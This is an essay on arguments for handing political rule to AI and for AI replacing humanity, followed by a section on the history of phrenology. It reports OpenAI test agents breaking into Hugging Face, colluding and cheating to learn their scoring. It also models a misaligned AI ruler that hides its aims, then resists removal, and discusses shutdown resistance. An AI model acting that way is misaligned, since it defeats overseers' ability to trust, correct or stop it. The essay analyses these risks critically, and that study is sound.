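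On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. The Assembly declared that inadequate preparation, whether political, economic, social or educational, "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It did not try to show that every colony was prepared, and the delegates knew from the violent crisis in the Congo that independence could go badly. Under the resolution, a governor's literacy figures gave him no right to stay, even if they were accurate. The resolution didn't bind states as a treaty would, but after it trusteeship was no longer a good reason for delay. In 2019 the International Court of Justice called its adoption "a defining moment" in decolonisation.

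The Assembly asserted a right without explaining why a people should prefer governing itself badly to being governed well by others. It hardly needed to, because colonial powers had so rarely governed well. A capable and benevolent AI would be a harder case than any the delegates faced. It would also rule every nation alike, whereas colonial powers denied others the self-government they kept for themselves. The resolution therefore can't settle whether people should hand power to such an AI, but it shows that they can reject a test of their readiness for self-government without first passing it.

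### Estlund and Brennan on expertise

The American philosopher David Estlund makes the kind of argument the Assembly left out, although he writes about democracy, not empire. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people any authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that does not give her the right to control his diet.

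Estlund holds that nobody may coerce others without a justification that every "qualified" (roughly, reasonable) point of view could accept. He thinks any attempt to name the wise will fail this requirement because reasonable people will disagree about who they are. He adds that educated voters might share biases, including some that nobody has noticed yet, that do more harm than their knowledge does good.

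This test depends on who counts as "qualified." If nearly everyone does, no government passes, since thoughtful anarchists reject democracy too. If fewer people do, a defender of AI rule can say that anyone who rejects a machine with a long record of excellent government is no longer reasonable. Estlund also accepts that a person can have authority over people who haven't consented, if it would be wrong for them to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and orders an uninjured passenger to help, and the passenger has to obey whether or not he agrees. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a comparable emergency could borrow this reasoning. But it supports only temporary powers, because the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive.

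In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, by putting Estlund's question to voters. He agrees that knowledge doesn't make anyone boss. But voters also exercise power over other people, and he thinks ignorance should disqualify them from it. He compares ignorant voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant has a right to a competent jury, and in Brennan's view citizens have a similar right not to be subject to decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He therefore has to prove only that badly informed people aren't entitled to power, not that well-informed people deserve it.

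One scheme he discusses already relies heavily on calculation. Everyone votes, answers a quiz on basic political facts, and states their age, income, race and so on. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government acts on that estimate.

All such schemes need somebody to write the quiz, and any party in power would be tempted to choose questions its own supporters can answer. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. Brennan replies that people should compare how epistocracy and democracy would work in practice, and adopt whichever does better. That is a fair standard, but there is a great deal of evidence about how democracies perform and almost none about epistocracies.

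An AI would get full marks on any such quiz. Under Brennan's principle, that alone wouldn't entitle it to rule, because a competent decision made in bad faith also violates people's rights.

### The handover proposals of 2026

Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover" appeared in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism by whose interests come first. A handoverist still puts human interests first, but thinks that aligned AIs in control may serve them best. This repeats the old promise that abler rulers will serve the ruled better, without claiming that the rulers matter more.

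Alexander describes five versions, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalism is the doctrine of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army later removed several elected governments in the name of protecting his republic. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. The Night Watchman would therefore restrict people far less than God would, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. For the God version, which Teslo thinks Alexander prefers, he suggests giving a fully aligned AI the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

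He also compares government to a service provider. If the comparison holds, people should judge a government by how well it serves them, as they judge an electricity company, and needn't care whether they run it themselves. Aristotle provides a good reply elsewhere in the *Politics*, where he observes that guests judge a feast better than the cook does. People who couldn't run a government can still tell whether it treats them well. Dissatisfied customers can also switch providers, so the comparison supports a government that people can dismiss, which is a reason for delegation and against the fifth version.

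The most detailed argument comes from Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the group's newsletter, gives three reasons to expect better decisions from AIs. Developers can design AIs to be good, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. Superintelligent AIs would be better at hard factual questions. And rapid technological change may require decisions faster than any human can make them.

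The AIs in this proposal would study moral philosophy and change their values when they found good arguments, rather than simply carry out what people want now. They would pursue the moral truth if there is one, and otherwise follow a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up with one theory, 30% with a second and 20% with a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with those shares of the seats would.

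Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions that people should check before most decisions change hands:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from studies of their internal workings.
- They are better at philosophy than the best humans, and sometimes reach moral views that no humans hold.
- Their preferences are stable, but they will revise them for good reasons and don't want to fix their present values for ever.
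- They are vastly more intelligent than people, and have already done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

The change could come gradually, for instance if legislators gave AIs political rights and AIs became so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Alternatively, a deal could let humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens elsewhere in the universe. To guard against a company or government that builds an AI to further its own interests, states could require the leading AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan first.

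Bentham's Bulldog argues against having humans make the decisions with an AI only advising them, because giving people a veto over a wiser AI would be like giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. People would also reject the advice they most needed. Past societies tolerated slavery and torture, ours has probably made mistakes as bad, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people least want to correct. If an AI told people to take wild animal suffering seriously, most would ignore it.

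The comparison with Carlsen holds only if he is trying to win. If spectators suspected that someone had paid him to lose, it would make sense to let even a beginner veto his moves. The argument about unwelcome advice is stronger, since people do often ignore good moral arguments. But it changes the promise, because someone who wants to overrule people for the sake of wild animals is no longer offering to serve those people's good as they understand it. Much of the essay's case also rests on the claim that the interests of enormous numbers of future digital minds could outweigh the loss of human self-government, which is partly a claim about whose existence matters.

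Other writers accept handover with less enthusiasm. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that as AIs become more capable, companies and governments that refuse to defer to them will fall behind, and that humans will eventually be unable to control them anyway. One of the main strategies is therefore to let AIs do almost all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood recommends doing this when AIs are only slightly more capable than the work requires. Bentham's Bulldog would wait until AIs are immensely superior before handing over most decisions. Weaker AIs may make worse decisions, but stronger ones would be harder to stop if they turned out to be misaligned.

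### Consent and the missing alternative

Teslo complains that concrete accounts of handover are hard to find, and considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Her main objections are that she can't see what democracy would mean under such a regime or when most of humanity would get to agree to it, and that nobody has explained how people could satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, as Alexander requires before handover. She also worries that people who live in comfort but no longer decide anything would struggle to be useful to one another.

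A world referendum might answer part of this, but the voters would give up their own power to change their minds and that of everyone born later. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would end it. Supporters of handover can fairly reply that an aligned ruler isn't a slave-owner. Bentham's Bulldog adds that countries don't let children vote and that human rule can also lock in bad institutions for centuries. But children grow up and get the vote. Human rule also leaves open the option of handing over later, whereas an AI that refused to give power back might leave humans with no options. Bentham's Bulldog partly concedes this by recommending that any early handover include a legal way for humans to take power back.

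Mowshowitz also thinks handover is a bad outcome, but he challenges its critics to name a stable arrangement that would keep humans in charge once somebody has built superintelligence. He accuses the AI companies of talking vaguely about democracy and hoping that people and wiser AIs will find a solution later.

Mowshowitz tests this on a proposal from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants humans to use AIs to monitor other AIs, and wants aligned systems to stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. Barak says this will fail on the current path and humans would quickly lose control. It would work only with a cap on the speed of progress, and he knows of no good way to set one. This supports Mowshowitz's point, since even a supporter of human control doesn't have a complete plan for it. But the lack of an alternative isn't evidence that an AI ruler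 would govern well, and could equally be a reason not to build superintelligence. Permanent handover would also be stable only in the sense that nobody could undo it, which would be just as true if the AI were misaligned.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the very idea of an AI ruler. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, before Alexander's essay, they argue that it is a mistake to see large language models as developing into agents with motives of their own. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relations among people. A person who consults a model is drawing on the work of the many people who wrote the text it learned from, though the machinery hides them. On this view, AI won't produce a bureaucracy free of human beings, and the future will be much messier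 than stories of an all-powerful machine suggest.

Farrell and Shalizi's denial that models are agents in the making looks doubtful after the events of that summer, but they still give people a good reason to ask who would control an AI government. Citizens who thought they had agreed to be ruled by a wise machine might find that they were ruled by the people who chose its training, owned its computers and wrote its instructions.

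### What a way back is worth

The benefit of handing rule to an AI depends on whether people can reverse the decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that human rule produces 100 units of benefit in each of 20 periods. An AI ruler has a 0.9 probability of being aligned, and it produces 150 units a period if aligned and none if misaligned. Under permanent handover, people keep the AI in either case. Under delegation, people discover in the first period if the AI is misaligned, then remove it and govern themselves again.

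| Arrangement | Total if the AI is aligned | Total if it is misaligned | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rule | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Permanent handover | 3,000 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Delegation with removal | 3,000 | 1,900 | 2,890 |

On these numbers, permanent handover does much better than human rule, so critics can't dismiss it just because the AI might be misaligned. Delegation does better still, because it gives people all the benefits of a good AI and keeps a bad one in power for only one period.

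But a misaligned ruler might harm people rather than just fail to help them. If it leaves them worse off by c units a period, the expected value of permanent handover is 0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 20c, or 2,700 − 2c, which is less than the 2,000 from human rule when c is more than 350. Delegation is worth 2,890 − 0.1c, so it remains better than human rule until c reaches 8,900.

Supporters of handover can object that human checks may slow the AI down, in which case an aligned one will produce less than 150. When a misaligned AI does no active harm, delegation is better than permanent handover only if the checks reduce output by less than about 10.6 units a period. That margin is narrow, so Bentham's Bulldog's complaint about human vetoes is a strong one in this case. The margin widens as the possible harm grows. If c is 1,000, permanent handover is worth only 700, while delegation is still worth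 2,070 even with checks that reduce output by 40 units a period.

All of this assumes that people can remove the AI. If it can prevent its own removal, delegation becomes a permanent handover, whatever its legal status. Suppose again that c is 1,000, and that supervision is free but attempts to remove a misaligned AI sometimes fail. Delegation then beats human rule only if removal succeeds in more than about 62% of cases. At 50%, delegation is worth 1,745, which is less than human rule is worth.

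A clever misaligned AI might also wait. It could govern perfectly for five periods while making itself impossible to remove, and do its damage only afterwards. With c at 1,000, the expected value of delegation would then be 1,275. People would have no warning because the first five periods would look the same as they would under an aligned AI, so a good record alone can't show that an AI is aligned. If Redwood Research is right that control eventually becomes infeasible, people would have to decide before then whether to build and trust such a system, because they might not be able to correct the decision later.

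### Whether abler systems have better motives

The 0.9 in the example is invented, like the other numbers, and the result depends heavily on it. Even if a misaligned AI does no active harm, permanent handover is better than human rule only when the chance of alignment is above two-thirds. If the AI can be reliably removed, delegation is better than human rule when that chance is above about one in eleven. Supporters of permanent handover would therefore have a much stronger case if intelligence tended to bring good motives with it.

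Events in 2026 count against relying on that. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that many agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with each other and joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents that summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They campaign against building superintelligence, so they have a reason to stress such cases, but OpenAI has acknowledged the attack.

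The agents apparently wanted something rather petty, and none of this shows that they wanted to rule anyone. They did serious damage because they were skilled enough to break into another company's systems, which a weaker model with the same motive would have failed to do.

The usual way of training models could produce a motive like this. Developers rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sometimes gives high scores to answers that only look good, a model may learn to aim for high scores instead of helping its users. A more capable model could be better at working out what the grader rewards, although safety training might prevent this.

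An AI that seeks high marks would be hard to assess as a ruler, because it would do well on whatever its supervisors measured. In the example above, it might pass the first period easily and reveal nothing about how it would rule afterwards.

Bentham's Bulldog says that today's models are already friendlier and more reflective than most people, and expects them to improve. Many users would agree about today's models, but friendliness in conversation doesn't meet the essay's own standard of proof. Consistently good behaviour in important situations where an AI could misbehave would be one acceptable form of evidence, and OpenAI's agents were in such a situation in July.

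## Claiming that the successor is worth more

Supporters of handover promise that AI rule would be good for the people under it. Successionists rely instead on the other half of step 4, the claim that the higher minds' existence is worth more. They don't have to promise humanity anything, because on their view even a happy and well-governed human race takes up room that something better could use.

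### Heirs, flames and bootloaders

Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes him in 1987 looking forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". A year later, in *Mind Children*, he predicted that people would live off the machines' work for a while. Then the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes while humanity, like an aged parent, silently faded away. He thought little had to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

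Moravec's comparison of intelligent machines to our children may console people who think succession is coming anyway, but it doesn't show that succession is better than a future with both humans and machines. Most parents want their children to outlive and outdo them, but parents die whether or not they have children, and nobody thinks that having a gifted daughter is a reason to die sooner.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, cares more about consciousness than ancestry. On his podcast, The Trajectory, in episodes such as *Joscha Bach*, he asks researchers how to define and create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. The journalist Sigal Samuel heard him speak at a symposium in New York in September 2025 and described the talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella called consciousness a flame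 and humanity a torch that may not be its best carrier. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine.

An AI that felt nothing would not be a "worthy" successor, because it would put the flame out. By Faggella's own standard, then, many ways of losing the world to machines would be disasters. His image also doesn't explain why humans would have to disappear, since one torch can light another without going out.

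In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis suggests that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She argues that no natural process lines up billions of transistors, so evolution had to produce carbon-based minds before digital ones could exist. A finch's beak is for cracking nuts although nobody designed it, and in her view humans may be for building superintelligence in the same sense. She adds that humans are "not the pinnacle of anything", since a kinder or more creative being is always possible.

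The beak is a poor model for this. Finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped their ancestors survive, but building superintelligence didn't help anyone's ancestors survive. Davis also recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. Few people would be comforted to learn that this was their purpose.

Davis therefore needs the superintelligence to be good, and she offers a bet. If goodness is real, silicon minds should be able to find it as well as biological ones can, and if nothing matters, we lose nothing when an AI destroys what we care about. She leaves out the possibility that things matter to people even if they don't matter objectively, in which case people would lose a great deal. An AI might also work out what is good without caring about it.

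Davis borrowed "bootloader" from Elon Musk, whose tone has changed. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but called it "increasingly probable" that they were. His October 2026 post called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres records that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Marcus may be right, but Musk's post did not say what should happen to humans afterwards, and Davis points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) also notes that Musk still warns about the risks of AI.

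### Shiller's three premises

The most careful version of the argument comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*. It has roughly three premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
2. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
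3. Humans have no claim to continue that overrides this.

Shiller concludes that the good and decent thing would be to let our species die out and give its resources to the artificial beings. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves everyone free to have children and doesn't say whether replacing ourselves is a duty or merely admirable. He accepts that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be wrong.

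Premise 1 assumes that machines can be conscious. Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, we have considerable reason to think the resulting mind would have experiences too. If he is wrong, replacing humans would leave a planet full of machines that work but experience nothing.

Suppose that each human generation is worth 1 unit, and that each artificial one is worth 3 if the machines are conscious and nothing if they aren't, with even odds. Over a hundred generations, replacing humans at once has an expected value of 150, compared with 100 for keeping them. Waiting ten generations to find out whether the machines are conscious, and then choosing, has an expected value of 190. Extinction is irreversible, so even someone who accepts the rest of the argument should wait if there is a good prospect of learning more. Shiller grants that people might never be able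 to know. In that case, replacement has the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness is above one in three, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the calculation.

Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty and prejudice, which we have because evolution favoured survival over happiness. That was a natural assumption in 2017, when many people pictured engineers choosing an AI's traits one by one. Developers now train models on human writing, reward them for results, and then test them to find out what traits they have. Nobody at OpenAI asked for agents that would break into another company's systems. The claim about efficiency isn't true yet either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip of the kind that runs a large language model can draw several hundred. Both problems may be temporary.

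Shiller supports premise 2 with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a small gain to ourselves. But a large policy change also affects who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would not have existed in the cooler one. We can't have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Shiller infers that heating the planet must be wrong because we would be choosing a worse future over a better one, and that we then have just as much reason to choose a very good future over an ordinary one.

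Another explanation of the example is that people born into drought and hunger lack things that anyone needs, and it is wrong to bring that about, whoever they turn out to be. This principle sets a minimum for future lives but doesn't require anyone to create the best lives possible. It would be wrong for a couple to knowingly have a child who would live in agony, but not to have an ordinary child when a happier one was possible. Shiller can reply that we still have some reason to prefer the better of two decent futures. Perhaps we do, but that reason would have to be very strong to justify ending the species.

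Premise 2 also sets no limit on replacement. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial beings. Those beings would have to be replaced in turn as soon as someone could design happier ones with little enough sacrifice.

Premise 3 depends partly on how bad it would be for the last humans to be the last. Shiller thinks they could live in comfort, but people want more than comfort. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses a similar idea to argue that human-like artificial beings who carried on after us could make our lives more meaningful. If so, replacement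 would harm the last humans less than Scheffler's argument suggests. But this is only a reason to create artificial offspring, which people can do while still having children.

Shiller thinks our attachment to humanity comes from bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a better account of such attachments in "Rescuing Conservatism", arguing that it is often reasonable to keep a valuable thing rather than exchange it for something more valuable. Someone who would trade an old friend for a wittier one hasn't understood friendship. This reason for keeping humanity doesn't depend on humans being better than AIs, so proving that AIs are better wouldn't refute it. But Cohen did allow that a big enough gain could justify the exchange, and Shiller promises a very big one.

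Because Shiller rules out force, his conclusion has little practical effect. More than eight billion people would have to decide against having children, and if one large community refused, the species would survive. Shiller could accept that outcome, since he would accept keeping a small number of humans for diversity. But anyone who wanted to ensure that humans were replaced would need methods he rejects.

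### Galton's gradual extinction

Francis Galton also hoped for replacement without killing. In a letter to *The Times* in 1873, he proposed encouraging Chinese people to settle on the coast of East Africa, where he expected them to multiply and supplant the Africans, whom he considered inferior. Ten years later, in *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, he wrote that the feeling against "the gradual extinction of an inferior race" was mostly unreasonable. He thought people who had this feeling were confusing the race with the individual, because a race could disappear if its rivals married earlier and had better livelihoods.

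Shiller's argument closely resembles premise 2. Both men ask which population would make better use of the space, think a population can end without seriously wronging anyone in it, and treat the resistance they expect as prejudice. Shiller also compares his principle to Julian Savulescu's "procreative beneficence", the principle that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Critics have often called that principle a new eugenics, though Savulescu addresses it to parents and not to the state.

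The comparison with Galton also fails in other ways. Shiller does not rank human groups, and he asks all of humanity, himself included, to make way for a successor. Galton wanted other people to make way. Shiller judges a life by how good it is for the one who lives it, whereas Galton cared mainly about what people's abilities were worth to the nation and to civilisation. Galton also came to favour force, and in his 1908 memoirs he called for "stern compulsion" to limit childbearing among people he classed as insane, feeble-minded, criminal or pauper.

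Galton's claims about races were also false, whereas a machine might really have a better life than any human. Most of what discredited his proposal therefore doesn't count against Shiller's. But both proposals raise the worry that somebody has to judge whose lives are better, and with AI, much of the evidence would come from the companies that make the systems being judged.

### The charge of speciesism

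Samuel reports that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed the quarrel, writes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page meant Musk was treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, so a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. The same would be true of a machine that could feel pain.

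Page's use of the word goes well beyond equal consideration, which would give a conscious AI's interests the same weight as similar human interests but wouldn't entitle it to take over. Singer argued against a right of superior minds. He asked how greater intelligence could entitle humans to exploit animals if it doesn't entitle one human to use another. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't entitle machines to exploit humans.

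Successionists can find some support elsewhere in Singer's work. He thinks it is worse to kill a being that has plans for its future than one that lives only in the present, and AIs might have richer plans than ours. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he also thought that a new animal might make up for the loss of one painlessly killed if the one killed had no sense of its own future, but not if it did, as humans do. This is an objection to killing people and replacing them, but not to Shiller's version, in which the species is replaced without anyone dying early.

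The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the charge of speciesism in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, three years after his death. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which some beings are important and others aren't. People who put humans first mean only that humans matter more to them, so they aren't making a false claim about the universe. He thought racism was different because racists usually offer bad reasons, such as claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" is a reason that people give openly and others understand.

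Williams then imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who understood humans better than humans do and decided that the world would be better with people under their management or gone. He thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

People have asked that question in support of many bad causes, and some racists appeal to loyalty alone. But loyalty can justify refusing a demand without justifying cruelty. A father may refuse to exchange his child for a more gifted one, but he may not hurt the neighbours' children. Similarly, loyalty may entitle humans to refuse to make way for machines, but not to torture a machine that could suffer.

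Samuel objects, much as Williams does, that no cosmic authority assigns value: "it's always value to someone. And we're valuable to us." A successionist can answer that if AIs were conscious, their lives would have value to them, and there might be far more of them than of us. Davis adds that values aren't bad just because they are strange, since much of what we call moral progress would have looked alien to earlier civilisations. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

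These answers do not necessarily refute Samuel's principle. If all value is value to someone, nobody loses anything when a possible AI never comes to exist, whereas people who want humanity to continue would lose something if it ended. But once conscious AIs existed, their lives would have value to them, so the principle gives people a better reason not to build a successor than to disregard one they have already built.

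### The dispute over the word "successionism"

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term covers only people who want newly built machines to displace us. Many people in Silicon Valley dislike that idea but want humans to become something else by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Some of them say ordinary humans could live alongside these posthumans. Torres thinks this is implausible because the posthumans would have no use for people who took up resources.

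Torres is right that the two camps have much in common. Shiller's argument would support either outcome, because it depends on how good the new lives are, not on whose descendants live them. Moravec didn't separate the two either, and *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon copying a human brain into a computer. But Torres also counts Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as "pro-extinctionists", partly because of a forecast that coexistence would fail, and a person can want coexistence while mistakenly expecting it to last.

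Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, gives a reason to keep a separate word for replacement by AI. He is a transhumanist who supports gradual, democratic enhancement of humans but opposes creating alien machine minds. He argues that our values depend on what we are, so nothing obliges us to create beings that would replace or govern us. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar first used this argument against transhumanists like Hughes.

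### Protection without authority

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which depends on whether it can be better or worse off. If an AI can suffer, people have a reason not to make it suffer. The same is true of babies and dogs, but no one thinks they should govern. A tax office, meanwhile, has authority even though it has no feelings. Authority therefore needs some basis other than moral status, such as the consent of the people who have to obey.

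Being worth more wouldn't give an AI the right to rule. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says he used to believe in replacement. He now says it doesn't follow that machines must take over the cosmos because they are superior, and notes that humans try to preserve many forms of life that they don't consider their equals. Nozick, as an objection to utilitarianism, imagined a "utility monster" that got so much more pleasure than anyone else from whatever it consumed that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. An AI with an enormous capacity for happiness might be like that. It would then have a huge claim on resources under utilitarianism, but still no right to rule.

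A better argument for giving AIs some authority comes from democracy. Adults who have to obey the law usually get a share in making it, and colonial powers denied people that share by calling them unready. If AIs had interests of their own and had to obey human laws, people would need a good reason to refuse them the vote. One such reason is that a company could copy a single AI a billion times before an election. Even without that problem, a vote is an equal share in power, so the argument supports including AIs in a society, not letting them rule it.

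Salib and Goldstein recommend economic rights for AIs, but not the right to vote. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, which doesn't require AIs to be conscious, just as corporations can own property without being conscious. Economic rights could still give AIs political power, since a very rich AI might buy influence as corporations do. A legislature that granted these rights would need to limit AIs' political spending.

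Anthropic has adopted a much smaller protection, which gives its models no power over anyone. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them, which took effect on 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the ban is a precaution, and it inconveniences few customers because few need to abuse a chatbot.

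Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because, he says, models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. He could be right about control even if he is wrong about consciousness. A model that treated staying switched on as part of its welfare would have a reason to resist shutdown, so a measure meant only to protect it would weaken people's authority over it. Developers may be able to reduce this danger by forbidding cruelty to models without teaching them that they have a right to keep running. But this danger isn't evidence that AIs can't suffer. If they could, and people could keep control only by ignoring their suffering, that would be a strong reason not to build them.

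## How the older doctrines won credibility

Critics raised good objections to the older doctrines early. Kelly Miller answered Frederick Hoffman within a year, and Walter Lippmann criticised the Army test results while Congress was still debating immigration. The doctrines spread anyway, so something besides the quality of their arguments must have persuaded people. Phrenology in Britain and eugenics in the United States won support in nearly opposite ways. British phrenologists built a mass following while universities shut them out, whereas American eugenicists had the support of leading universities almost from the start.

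### Combe and his readers

George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer, first learned of phrenology from a hostile article in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1815, and he agreed with the article. *The Greatest Discovery Ever Communicated to Mankind* (Davie, 2015) describes how Combe changed his mind. Johann Spurzheim, a former collaborator of Franz Joseph Gall, came to a dinner party with a human brain in a paper bag and dissected it in front of the guests. Spurzheim taught that the mind consists of separate faculties, that each faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that a large organ raises a bump on the skull. Combe went to Spurzheim's lectures and helped found the Edinburgh Phrenological Society in 1820. Enthusiasts set up more than forty other societies in Britain over the next fifteen years.

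Combe lectured and wrote about phrenology for three decades. He met Samuel Morton on a tour of the United States between 1838 and 1840, and Morton printed an essay by Combe as an appendix to *Crania Americana*.

George Combe's main book, *The Constitution of Man* (1828), sold only a few hundred copies at first, according to Literary Hub's *How Did Phrenology Get So Popular in Victorian Society?* Sales rose sharply in the 1830s, when a bequest from William Henderson, a wealthy phrenologist, paid for cheaper editions, one priced at one shilling and sixpence. By 1860 readers had bought about 100,000 copies in Britain and 200,000 in America. The historian John van Wyhe puts worldwide sales by 1899 at more than 350,000, many times those of Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

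These figures overstate the number of convinced phrenologists, because the mental organs take up a fairly small part of the book. Much of it is about natural laws that people must obey to be healthy and happy. A reader could follow Combe's advice on diet and exercise without believing in an organ of Hope.

Phrenology suited people who were trying to better themselves. Combe held that people inherit the size of each organ of the brain but can make it more active by using it, much as a blacksmith strengthens his arm. Davie finds that most supporters came from the aspiring professional and commercial middle classes, who felt excluded from political power. If the laws of nature were a better guide to policy than tradition, these people had as much right to an opinion as any landowner. Phrenology also let them feel superior to the working poor. Combe thought the poor could improve only within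 limits and would escape poverty only by accepting the guidance of their social superiors.

He ranked the skulls of different nations, but unlike some others who did so, he opposed slavery all his life and doubted the value of imperial expansion.

Combe also offered his services to prisons. At Newcastle Gaol in 1835 he examined an eighteen-year-old, T. S., and found large organs of Destructiveness and Amativeness (sexual love). He concluded that T. S. had probably committed an assault "connected with women". He thought theft possible but less likely, and judged T. S. capable of improvement. Assault and theft covered much of what could put an eighteen-year-old in gaol, so Combe had a good chance of being right about at least one of them.

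### Who counted as a scientist in Edinburgh

William Hamilton, a professor at Edinburgh University and later a well-known philosopher, explained why phrenological readings proved little. If a man with a large organ of Destructiveness turned out to be gentle, a phrenologist could say that the organ was inactive. The idea that effort could change an organ's activity had attracted self-improvers to phrenology, and it also let phrenologists dismiss contrary evidence.

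Hamilton therefore tested claims about whole groups, which phrenologists could not defend by appealing to one person's temperament. He described several of these tests in an account that van Wyhe reprints in *Hamilton on Phrenology*. Phrenologists located sexual appetite in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and held that it was proportionally larger in males. Hamilton weighed more than 1,000 brains from over 50 species and found no species in which this was true. In women the cerebellum weighed about a seventh as much as the rest of the brain, and in men about an eighth. He also compared the skulls of murderers in the university's museum with nearly 200 ordinary skulls and found the murderers had smaller organs of Destructiveness.

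Hamilton's most damaging finding was about the frontal sinuses, hollow spaces inside the bone of the forehead. Every skull he inspected had them, but their size varied greatly and nobody could judge it from outside. They lay over sixteen of the phrenologists' organs, so a bump in that region might correspond to nothing in the brain. Hamilton had some odd ideas of his own, including a theory that the cerebellum governs nutrition, but this objection didn't depend on them.

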